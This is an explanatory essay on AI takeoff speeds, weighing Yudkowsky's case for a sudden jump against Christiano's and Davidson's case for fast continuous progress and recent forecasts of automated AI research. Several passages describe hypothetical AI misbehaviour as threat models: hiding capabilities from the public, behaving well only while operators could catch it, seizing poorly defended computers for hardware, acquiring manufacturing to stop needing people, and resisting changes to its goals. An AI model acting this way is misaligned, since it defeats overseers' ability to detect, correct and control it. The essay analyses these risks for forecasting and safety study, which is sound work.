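# Gradual or sudden: how dangerous AI capabilities might emerge, and what that means for risk

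## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers who expect such a period disagree about its shape and length. Some think that one system will be far more capable than anything before it. Others expect a long series of systems, each a little better than the last, but disagree about whether the series would take months or decades. The shape and length of takeoff affect how much warning people would get of dangerous abilities and how much they could do in response.

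The debate starts from an argument in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human help, is now called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion occurs if the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating.

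The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes Good's passage and breaks the reasoning into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. Chalmers cautiously takes "soon" to mean "within decades", but says that years would be a reasonable guess and that some people would say days for the last step.

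So the argument fits a very wide range of speeds and steps of any size. A long chain of machines, each 1 per cent better than its designer, satisfies the premises as well as a single enormous leap does. Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, interprets Good's argument as gradual. On this reading, by the time an ultraintelligent machine exists, an almost ultraintelligent one will already exist, and the new machine will have only a modest advantage over people working with the older machines.

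### Step size, calendar time and visibility

Writers on AI use "slow" for progress without jumps, progress that takes many years, and sometimes progress that everyone can watch, but none of these implies the others.

Progress is gradual, or continuous, when each system is only a little better than the one before, however quickly the systems follow one another. A sudden jump, or discontinuity, is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level ability), the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs, worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

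That figure depends on which earlier rate the analyst extends. AI Impacts generally assumed either a straight line or an exponential curve in its historical studies, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the old trend would have been badly wrong, whether or not any single invention caused the speedup.

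Gradual progress can be quick. Barnett's example is image generation. In 2014 researchers used generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two networks against each other, to make poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the pictures were nearly photorealistic. Each paper in between made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead.

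An invented series shows how far this can go. Suppose that a score of 100 on some broad test marks human level, and that a company's current system scores 50. Every new system scores 10 per cent more than the one before. The first new system takes six months to build. Because each system helps to build its successor, every later one takes a fifth less time than the one before it. (The time needed to go once round this loop is the generation time.)

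| System | Score | Months since the start | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 50 | 0 | |
| 8th new system | 107 | 25.0 | 25 months |
| 16th | 230 | 29.2 | 4 months |
| 24th | 492 | 29.9 | 3 weeks |
| 32nd | 1,056 | 30.0 | 4 days |

The company takes about two years to go from half of human level to just above it, and then only five months to reach ten times human level. No single step equals more than six months of progress at the original pace, so the series contains no sudden jump, but its last five months contain twelve years of progress at that pace. AI Impacts makes the same point about feedback loops in general, that rapid enough acceleration is not strictly a discontinuity but would be much like one for the people living through it.

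The numbers are arbitrary, and the end of the series is unrealistic because it requires the company to build a new system in hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that such growth could be cut short if each generation takes some minimum time to build. But the paper also describes how progress could be fast without runaway acceleration. If AI made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human-only pace, with the shape of the curve unchanged.

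Whether progress looks gradual or sudden also depends on who can see it. If the company released only every eighth system and kept the rest for internal use, its employees would see gradual progress, but the public would see only the systems in the table, each scoring more than twice as high as the last and arriving at shrinking intervals. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) worry about a similar gap in knowledge of how much AI research AI systems already do. The leading companies are best placed to track this from the inside, while outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals, which the researchers consider far less reliable.

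### Defining takeoff by the clock and by the economy

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The takeoff starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater than the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity. Along the way, the system passes what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, explains that duration matters because it affects which responses are feasible. Governments could react and developers could test more powerful systems in increments if the takeoff lasted decades, but not if it lasted an afternoon.

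Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow, so an eight-month takeoff is "moderate" in Bostrom's terms and "fast" in theirs. Neither scheme specifies the size of the steps. The invented series takes five months to go from human level to ten times that, so it would be moderate or fast depending on the scheme, even though it is entirely gradual.

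Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than clock time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes this definition. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. A slow takeoff therefore includes a stage in which AI has already transformed the economy but has not yet had its most extreme effects. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects such a stage because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version.

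A "slow" takeoff of this kind would still be very fast by ordinary standards. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, reports that Christiano compares it to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the pace. The forum writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objects to the word for this reason. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development all along, so very advanced systems may well arrive sooner than they would if AI contributed little until the end. Policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have more time, when they may have less. It is clearer to use "fast" and "slow" for calendar time, and "gradual" and "sudden" for the size of the steps.

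Christiano's test can also give a misleading result. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how output could jump even though the technology had improved gradually, if AI hardly affects the economy until it is close to transforming it. World output might also never double within a year. Barnett calls the belief that it never will "no takeoff" and notes that this belief is compatible with superintelligent computers one day existing.

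### Ability, effects and danger

Bostrom's durations concern what AI systems can do, while Christiano's test concerns their effect on the world, which may come much later. Sarma and colleagues treat technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

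The danger from an AI system can rise suddenly even when its underlying skill improves gradually. For example, a system might need to complete 20 steps in a row to break into a computer network, with any failure ending the attempt. Over three years, its chance of success at each step might rise in nearly a straight line, from 70 per cent to 80, then 90, then 99. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing an intrusion would go from less than one in a thousand to about 1 per cent, then 12 per cent, then 82 per cent, with most of the increase in the final year.

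Suppose the company spent those three years using the system only to find security flaws in its own network. This would barely affect economic statistics, but a thief who copied the system in the third year could do serious damage with it. If the company then started selling it, the system would affect the world within weeks, even though its ability had not changed. Researchers call such unused capacity an overhang, whether it is undeployed ability or idle chips. Danger can also fall while ability rises, if customers use the system to fix flaws in their networks faster than attackers can exploit them.

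### Why human level is a range

Takeoff begins at "roughly human-level ability", which is imprecise partly because people differ in ability. Chalmers puts one milestone at the average human and the next at the most intelligent one. Good thought the distance between people of different ability was short for a machine. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) guessed that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much as one with a small lizard's, but that spending a small percentage more would then buy "the baby Newton and better".

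Using a single scale also means assuming that machines gain abilities in the same proportions as people do. Chalmers makes this assumption explicitly, as a simplification. But a system can be far better than people at some skills and far worse at others. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which must be acceptable at every skill driving requires before it can replace a human driver. By the time it manages the hardest of those skills, it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the first AI system able to do everything a person can do would be superhuman at much of it.

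If that is right, AI reaches human level over a period rather than at a single moment. The period starts when systems overtake people at some important skills and ends when they overtake them at the last. Good's loop depends mainly on AI research skills, and AI Impacts observes that it could start well before anyone recognised a system as human-level in general. An observer who waited for AI to match people at everything before measuring the takeoff might therefore miss most of it. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal Barnett summarises, avoids such thresholds and would track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises.

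### Learning from weaker systems

These differences affect risk because they determine how much people can learn from weaker systems before dangerous ones exist. An AI system might behave well while its developers can correct it, then turn against them once they cannot. If a single system might leap far past all the others, its developers have to get its aims right before they deploy it. Barnett argues that if each system is only slightly more able than its predecessors, developers can deal with misbehaviour as it appears, because the first systems to defect will do limited damage, people can shut them down, and slightly older systems can help monitor newer ones. CeSIA likewise expects safety measures tested on weaker systems to carry over more reliably when progress is continuous. But small steps help little if people don't have time to study each system. In the invented series, the last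 sixteen systems appear within 25 days. A team that needed a month to examine the sixteenth system would finish after the thirty-second was already running, with a score more than four times as high.

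## The case for a sudden jump

The best-known case for a sudden jump comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of it dates from a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely quickly. The most detailed version of the case is Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

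In the report's main scenario, a company, university or government develops an AI system that starts improving itself repeatedly, without levelling off. Getting from there to superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years. At some point the system becomes able to build its own advanced manufacturing technology. For example, it might email DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, then use the proteins to build molecular factories. After that it would no longer need people, and what happened next would depend mainly on its aims.

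Some arguments for this scenario support a strictly sudden jump, while others support a continuous climb that is over before anyone can respond. Yudkowsky cares little about the difference. In an online exchange with Christiano (2021), he grants that some part of the process will always look continuous in hindsight, but denies that this makes the effects gradual.

Bostrom shares part of this view. *Superintelligence* treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. The effort could rise steeply once the system does most of the work of improving itself. The resistance could drop if developers found one last missing piece of software, or if a lot of idle hardware were available.

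### Chimpanzees, humans and missing abilities

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy, although the human brain is about four times as large. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees can't get even a tenth of the way there. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, says this contrast "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

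Scott Alexander's summary of the debates, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), adds a comparison with primates. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI worked the same way, developers could scale up their systems several times with modest results, then scale up once more and get a system that could take over the world.

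The evidence is weak because the human and chimpanzee lineages separated millions of years ago. *Hard Takeoff* acknowledges that this was long enough for many complex adaptations, so human intelligence may be the sum of a long series of changes. But that series could still be quick relative to the history of animal evolution. Alexander estimates that the lineages separated about seven million years ago, whereas complex animals became common roughly 500 million years ago. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. Alexander calls this a "very very unlikely and forced comparison", and it gives no reason to expect AI to develop at the same relative pace.

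Yudkowsky's threshold argument draws on technology as well as apes. A technology can contain nearly all the parts of its successor and still achieve almost none of its results. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not just aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees already have perception, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that humans added some capacity for reflection. If developers assembled a similar set of capacities, they could then run the finished design on a hundred times as much hardware, which evolution could not do.

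### The narrow human range

Like Good, Yudkowsky thinks that people differ little in ability when measured on a wider scale. The "village idiot" and "Einstein" are at opposite ends of the everyday scale, but almost in the same place on a longer one that starts with a rock and passes through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than the average scientist, apparently without a much larger brain.

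If so, an AI could climb the long scale at a steady rate and still take people by surprise. Observers using the everyday scale would see it below the bottom for decades, then passing through the whole human range in a short time. This could happen without any discontinuity in the technology, but only if the range of human ability is a short distance for engineers to cross, as it was for evolution.

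Yudkowsky argues that AI would probably advance quickly from the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, to that of modern humans. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce modern humans, which suggests to him that the second stage is easier. If engineers needed eighty years for the first stage, he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety for the second. They could still get stuck if they had reached the *erectus* level by an unrelated method that did not extend further, much as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. This exception matters because AI systems do not gain skills in the order that animals did.

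### Objections to the evolution analogy

Christiano's main objection is that evolution was not selecting for technology. Chimpanzees' ancestors gained little from being slightly better at science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could have gone unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and will use them even in crude form. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to open a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from nearly nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

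Yudkowsky replies that evolution never selected for nuclear engineering in humans either. It selected for chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, and the resulting abilities were enough for nuclear physics. He argues that, because of how minds work, a fairly small number of genetic changes can open up a great many fields at once, even if evolution wasn't selecting for them. He concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. By then, gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network bit by bit to reduce its errors, had produced systems with wider but shallower abilities than an animal at a comparable stage.

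The reply shows that very general designs exist and that some of them are close to much less general ones, but not that developers will get from one to the other in a single step. If a weak form of reflection makes a product somewhat better, companies have a reason to build it first. Alexander was persuaded that the analogy should not carry much weight, which seems right, at least about the size of the step.

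Another objection, which Yudkowsky sets out at length, is that culture explains much of the human advantage over chimpanzees. No human brain invented electricity from nothing. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and language lets them build on one another's discoveries. Going from no sharing of knowledge to 1 per cent of perfect sharing might bring a far greater gain than going from 1 per cent to 99. If so, most of the human advantage came from starting to share knowledge, which can happen only once, and a better brain need not bring another gain of the same size.

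Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. They exchange ideas through slow speech and writing, and each new scientist needs years of schooling. AI systems could copy a trained mind thousands of times and might pass skills to one another directly. The printing press brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write, which suggests that the important gains from communication did not all come at the start. There may also be further thresholds, such as an AI's ability to rewrite its own code.

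This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the case for a jump depend on particular advantages of software, such as copying, rather than on the history of apes. Weaker AI systems would also have those advantages.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky wanted to replace such comparisons with a theory of what drives growth. The report's central idea is "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI system can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, make its computers faster or improve its own algorithms. Each of these lets it think better, which helps it make further improvements. The returns are how much it improves for a given amount of work. If they are high enough, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible.

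The report illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a tiny change in *k* can turn decline into growth, and the speed of that growth depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes to produce the next.

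Yudkowsky does not claim that minds are like uranium, but uses *k* to separate three possibilities:

- If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Each gain in ability costs exponentially more work than the last, and the process soon stops.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, AI adds to growth much as new technology already does. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- If *k* is well above 1 and the generation time is short, there is an intelligence explosion.

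Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because AI would change what drives progress. People invented farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains, and could not use those inventions to enlarge or redesign them, but an AI could improve its own mind. According to his report, adding more minds helps least. A laboratory cannot, for example, replace one human researcher with ten chimpanzees. Making minds larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most.

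#### Evidence from chess, chips and brains

Chess offers evidence for both sides. Exponential increases in computing power raise a fixed program's rating only linearly, which suggests diminishing returns. But the programs themselves also improved. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth as many operations per second. An estimate based only on hardware would have missed most of this progress.

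Chips double in power about every 18 months, a trend that human researchers produced while thinking at a constant speed. If the researchers ran on the chips, a naive calculation says the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe these numbers, and he expects new chips to matter little because factories take so long to build. He uses the example to argue that a trend in calendar time depends on who is doing the research. Intel also had to spend exponentially more on research to keep the trend going, although computing power grew faster than the spending.

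Evolution suggests that the returns to greater intelligence did not fall sharply. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If better brain design had left little use for further thinking, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. The brain grew instead, so the improvements must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and needs some 875 generations to do so among half a million individuals. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear. If each improvement in intelligence had been worth far less than the one before, evolution would have stalled, but the fossil record shows no sign that each new stage took ten times as long as the last.

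A selection effect could distort this record, because nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Yudkowsky draws on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which implies that any extremely unlikely steps should be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history. The few million years between apes and humans are too short to plausibly be such a step.

Even so, the evolutionary record is better evidence of how hard it was to reach human intelligence than of how hard it would be to go beyond it. Reproductive success is only loosely related to scientific ability, and selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which would make progress look easier than it was. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who thinks the difficulty rises sharply just above human level bears the burden of proof. People evolved to hunt and outwit rivals, not to design algorithms, so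 they are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible.

#### What the theory leaves open

Yudkowsky never estimates *k*. He also gives no date for the explosion and no figure for how much more able a mind becomes with more hardware but the same algorithms. He leaves open whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, and whether an AI that reached human level by improving itself might already have used up the easy gains. His guess at how able a system must be to start the process covers a huge range, from well above an improved program for optimising code to well below many fast copies of von Neumann. He proposes that researchers write down possible growth curves and reject those that conflict with history. Even then, he expects them to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, not to predict when events would happen.

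Hanson thought this argument relied on too much theory and too little data, and preferred to extrapolate from earlier economic transitions. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason this way choose different precedents and get different answers. Hanson chose farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the trend in computer chips. Yudkowsky argued that extrapolation works well for this year's Christmas shopping because it resembles last year's, but that AI that redesigns itself would differ more from the earlier transitions than they did from one another.

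Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools, and Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should take over the world when that team had not come close. In a comment that the two reprint, Yudkowsky points to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not improve the brains of the people using them.

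*Hard Takeoff* goes further and argues that self-improvement should either die out or accelerate too fast for people to follow, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The post's equation does not establish this. It contrasts a fixed return, *y* = *mt*, with a reinvested one, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives exponential growth. But as a reader pointed out in the comments, *m* can have any value, so growth could be as slow as interest in a savings account.

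Yudkowsky responded to a similar complaint by arguing that the speeds that suit humans are a small part of an enormous range of possible speeds. A commenter reasonably replied that AI starts out on the human timescale, because people do the early work and build the hardware. If AI takes over research bit by bit, the pace of improvement has to pass through the speeds in between. How quickly it does so depends on the returns, which the post does not measure.

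### Chips and data waiting for a method

An overhang could produce something closer to a literal jump, even without powerful feedback. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a large amount of computing power. If 10,000 times as much hardware made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also apply to 10,000 times as much hardware, so it might lead to more improvements than it would have before. By comparison, the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

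The post also describes subtler overhangs. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran two billion cycles a second. If someone worked out how to do high-quality thinking on such processors, it might be far faster than human thought from the first day. Existing scientific data may also contain discoveries nobody has noticed, which a better reasoner could find without new experiments.

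Whether a sudden jump is likely depends largely on how close the first capable system is to the limits of the available hardware. Yudkowsky accepts that the system might already use a large share of the world's computing power and still think slowly, in which case it could not speed up by spreading to more machines. It might gain more from better algorithms, because each improvement would apply to so much hardware, but he is unsure about this.

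The report also argues that a single AI would need less hardware to overtake human researchers than simple estimates suggest. Multiplying the world's population by a rough figure for the brain's processing power gives about 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second. But few people do AI research, and those who do must sleep, spend years at school and explain their ideas in words. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as remains after accounting for these limits. He doesn't calculate this, and he assumes that the project has algorithms at least as good as the brain's.

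### Why the economy might not show it coming

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky rejects the intermediate boom that Christiano expects. He predicts that world output will keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, so there might never be a measurable boom.

The main reason to expect a sudden jump is that ability is often not what holds the economy back. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but trials and approvals take much longer, so designing one in an hour would save little time. AI that could build houses cheaply would still face the planning rules that stop people from building them now. Research prototypes may also be well ahead of anything on sale. An AI that acted without permission would avoid these delays, so it could have a vast effect even though its predecessors had hardly any.

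Dangerous capabilities might also seem to appear suddenly because an AI hid them. Alexander describes a hostile system whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before the system can build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to seem less capable than it is for a year. Its actual ability would grow smoothly during that year, but the public record would show little change.

Neither reason requires a jump in the technology. However, they make the view hard to test, because economic growth would look ordinary both before such a catastrophe and if AI were simply not very powerful. A large boom would count against Yudkowsky's forecast, but the absence of one would be weak evidence for it.

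### When alignment has to work the first time

Alignment is the work of giving AI systems aims that their developers and users would endorse. Developers can test it on weak systems, but a system that cannot do much damage has few chances to reveal that it would. In the exchange, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. An AI that is certain it can hide everything no longer has that reason, so a small increase in ability may completely change how it behaves. Before that point, operators might see the system avoiding actions they dislike and conclude that their training had worked.

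Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, bring this argument to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Steven Adler's review describes how the book compares AI to space probes. Engineers can test a Mars lander on Earth, but they can only approximate the conditions it will meet, and they cannot repair it if it fails on arrival. For AI, the equivalent of arrival is the first time a system could overpower people if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares consider AI the harder problem because rocket engineers have a precise science to work with.

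This argument depends on a point of no return, but not on a sudden jump. Some system will be the first that could succeed in taking control, even if it is only 1 per cent more able than the one before. A jump would make the problem worse because developers would have no similar but weaker system to study. Even with small steps, they would have to work out whether a system behaved well because it had good aims or because it had no opportunity to misbehave. A review in Lawfare finds that the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Gradual progress is most relevant to the last of these questions.

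Other parts of the case for danger do not depend on speed. Yudkowsky separates three claims from the intelligence explosion: that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, that human values are too complicated to specify simply, and that most goals give an AI reasons to acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. All three could be true even if progress took fifty years. People could also lose control without any one system getting far ahead of the others, because improved algorithms would spread easily between AI systems but not to human brains, leaving humans like a country that cannot import the technology its neighbours use.

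The claim that one project would decide the outcome depends much more on a jump, or at least on a very fast rise in capability. In Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario, a rival that starts seven days behind falls so far behind that the leading AI can shut it down. Only the leading AI's aims then matter. If many systems advanced together, partial success would have some value. Even if only one AI in a million shared human values, it might secure a millionth of the universe's resources for those values, which Yudkowsky considers a great deal.

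Yudkowsky also doubts that people would make good use of any extra warning gradual progress might give them. In the 2021 exchange, he imagines a company that profits from a weaker AI for six months before a stronger one arrives, then comments, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." That conclusion depends on alignment being too hard to solve in the extra time and on at least one developer going ahead anyway. Arguments about whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden cannot establish either condition.

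## The case for continuous but very fast progress

Many researchers reject the idea of a single great leap but still expect takeoff to last only a few years, or even less than one. On this view, the danger comes from how quickly each new system follows the last. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the standard argument against the leap. It also predicted that AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, but more recent forecasts, including Christiano's own, cast doubt on that prediction.

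### A slightly worse version comes first

The argument assumes that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that this version would affect the world nearly as much. If both assumptions are true, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Christiano expected AI that could raise world growth to about 50 per cent a year before any AI could raise it to 100 per cent, and thought the gap would probably be years.

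Christiano thinks this pattern has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with too little fissile material hardly explodes at all, so there was no slightly worse atomic bomb that did nearly as much damage.

Christiano answers most arguments for a jump by saying that a weaker version of the same change would come first. He argues that if a powerful AI could improve itself, a weaker one would already have been doing so more slowly. If a developer could get a leap in ability by scaling up a trained model, someone would have scaled up a cruder model earlier. If there is a threshold at which AI becomes fully general, he expects AI to cross it well before it can transform the economy. These replies all depend on the second premise, because a weaker AI that nobody found useful would attract little investment and change very little, even if it was easy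 to build.

If the premises hold, companies and governments will already be using many AI systems for research, security and monitoring that are almost as good as the first one to pass human level. Christiano thought that even an AI counterpart to a chimpanzee, built to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. But by the time such an AI arrived, the world would be full of systems only slightly weaker than it.

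Continuous progress gives less protection when it is fast, because small steps between one system and the next don't guarantee small gaps between competitors. At the ordinary pace of progress, a rival six months behind is close. If AI has made research ten times faster at the leading company, the same delay equals five years of progress at the old pace.

Christiano also argued that a "slow" takeoff means larger effects sooner. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2035 whether progress is gradual or sudden. With a sudden jump, the world of 2033 might look fairly normal, with AI as one industry among many, whereas with gradual progress AI would already be overturning the economy. So people who expect gradual progress should plan for upheaval before the most dangerous systems exist. If the gradual boom instead began only when the jump would have happened, superintelligence would arrive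 later, and a slow takeoff would leave more time.

### Davidson's model of automation

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives numerical estimates for a takeoff of this kind. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model starts with the computing power that developers use to train their largest AI system, which depends on how much they spend and how much computing a dollar buys. Better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computing, so the model multiplies this computing power by the algorithms' efficiency to get "effective compute".

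As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the tasks people are paid to do, measured by economic value. This makes AI more profitable, so companies spend more on chips and training. AI also does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. Effective compute then grows more quickly, and the cycle repeats. Two things slow the cycle. Discoveries get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and people still have to do the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

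An example with invented numbers shows why the feedback matters. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every task as to do a fifth of them. If each year spending doubles, chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year and increases 10,000-fold in a little over five years. For that to happen in three years, effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year on average, so the feedback has to speed up growth a great deal during that time.

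Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

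The estimate depends heavily on the gap between the two milestones, which nobody could measure in 2023. If doing every task took only 100 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them, growth at any steady rate would close the gap in half the time.

### The feedback loop inside AI companies

Davidson's loop runs through the whole economy, but a company could use AI to speed up its own research before AI can do a fifth of the world's work. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned about this narrower loop in a paper from the University of Cambridge. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

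GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These AI researchers would help build better systems, which would enlarge the effective workforce again.

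Their evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Stan. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The authors extend such trends to suggest, tentatively, that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

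In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), the pioneers do not treat such an explosion as certain. The obstacles they name are limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They argue for acting early because, once an intelligence explosion begins, governments' "window for action may close."

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

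The most detailed forecasts of a fast, continuous climb come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. In one ending, the leading company keeps racing and its AI takes over; in the other, the company slows down and people keep control. Co-author Eli Lifland discusses the scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

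In August 2026 the group judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also forecast when there would be an "automated coder", which they define as AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland was very unsure, and put a 10 per cent chance on dates after October 2070.

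One of their methods starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Using the doubling time of about three and a half months that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff moves the date six months earlier, to November 2027.

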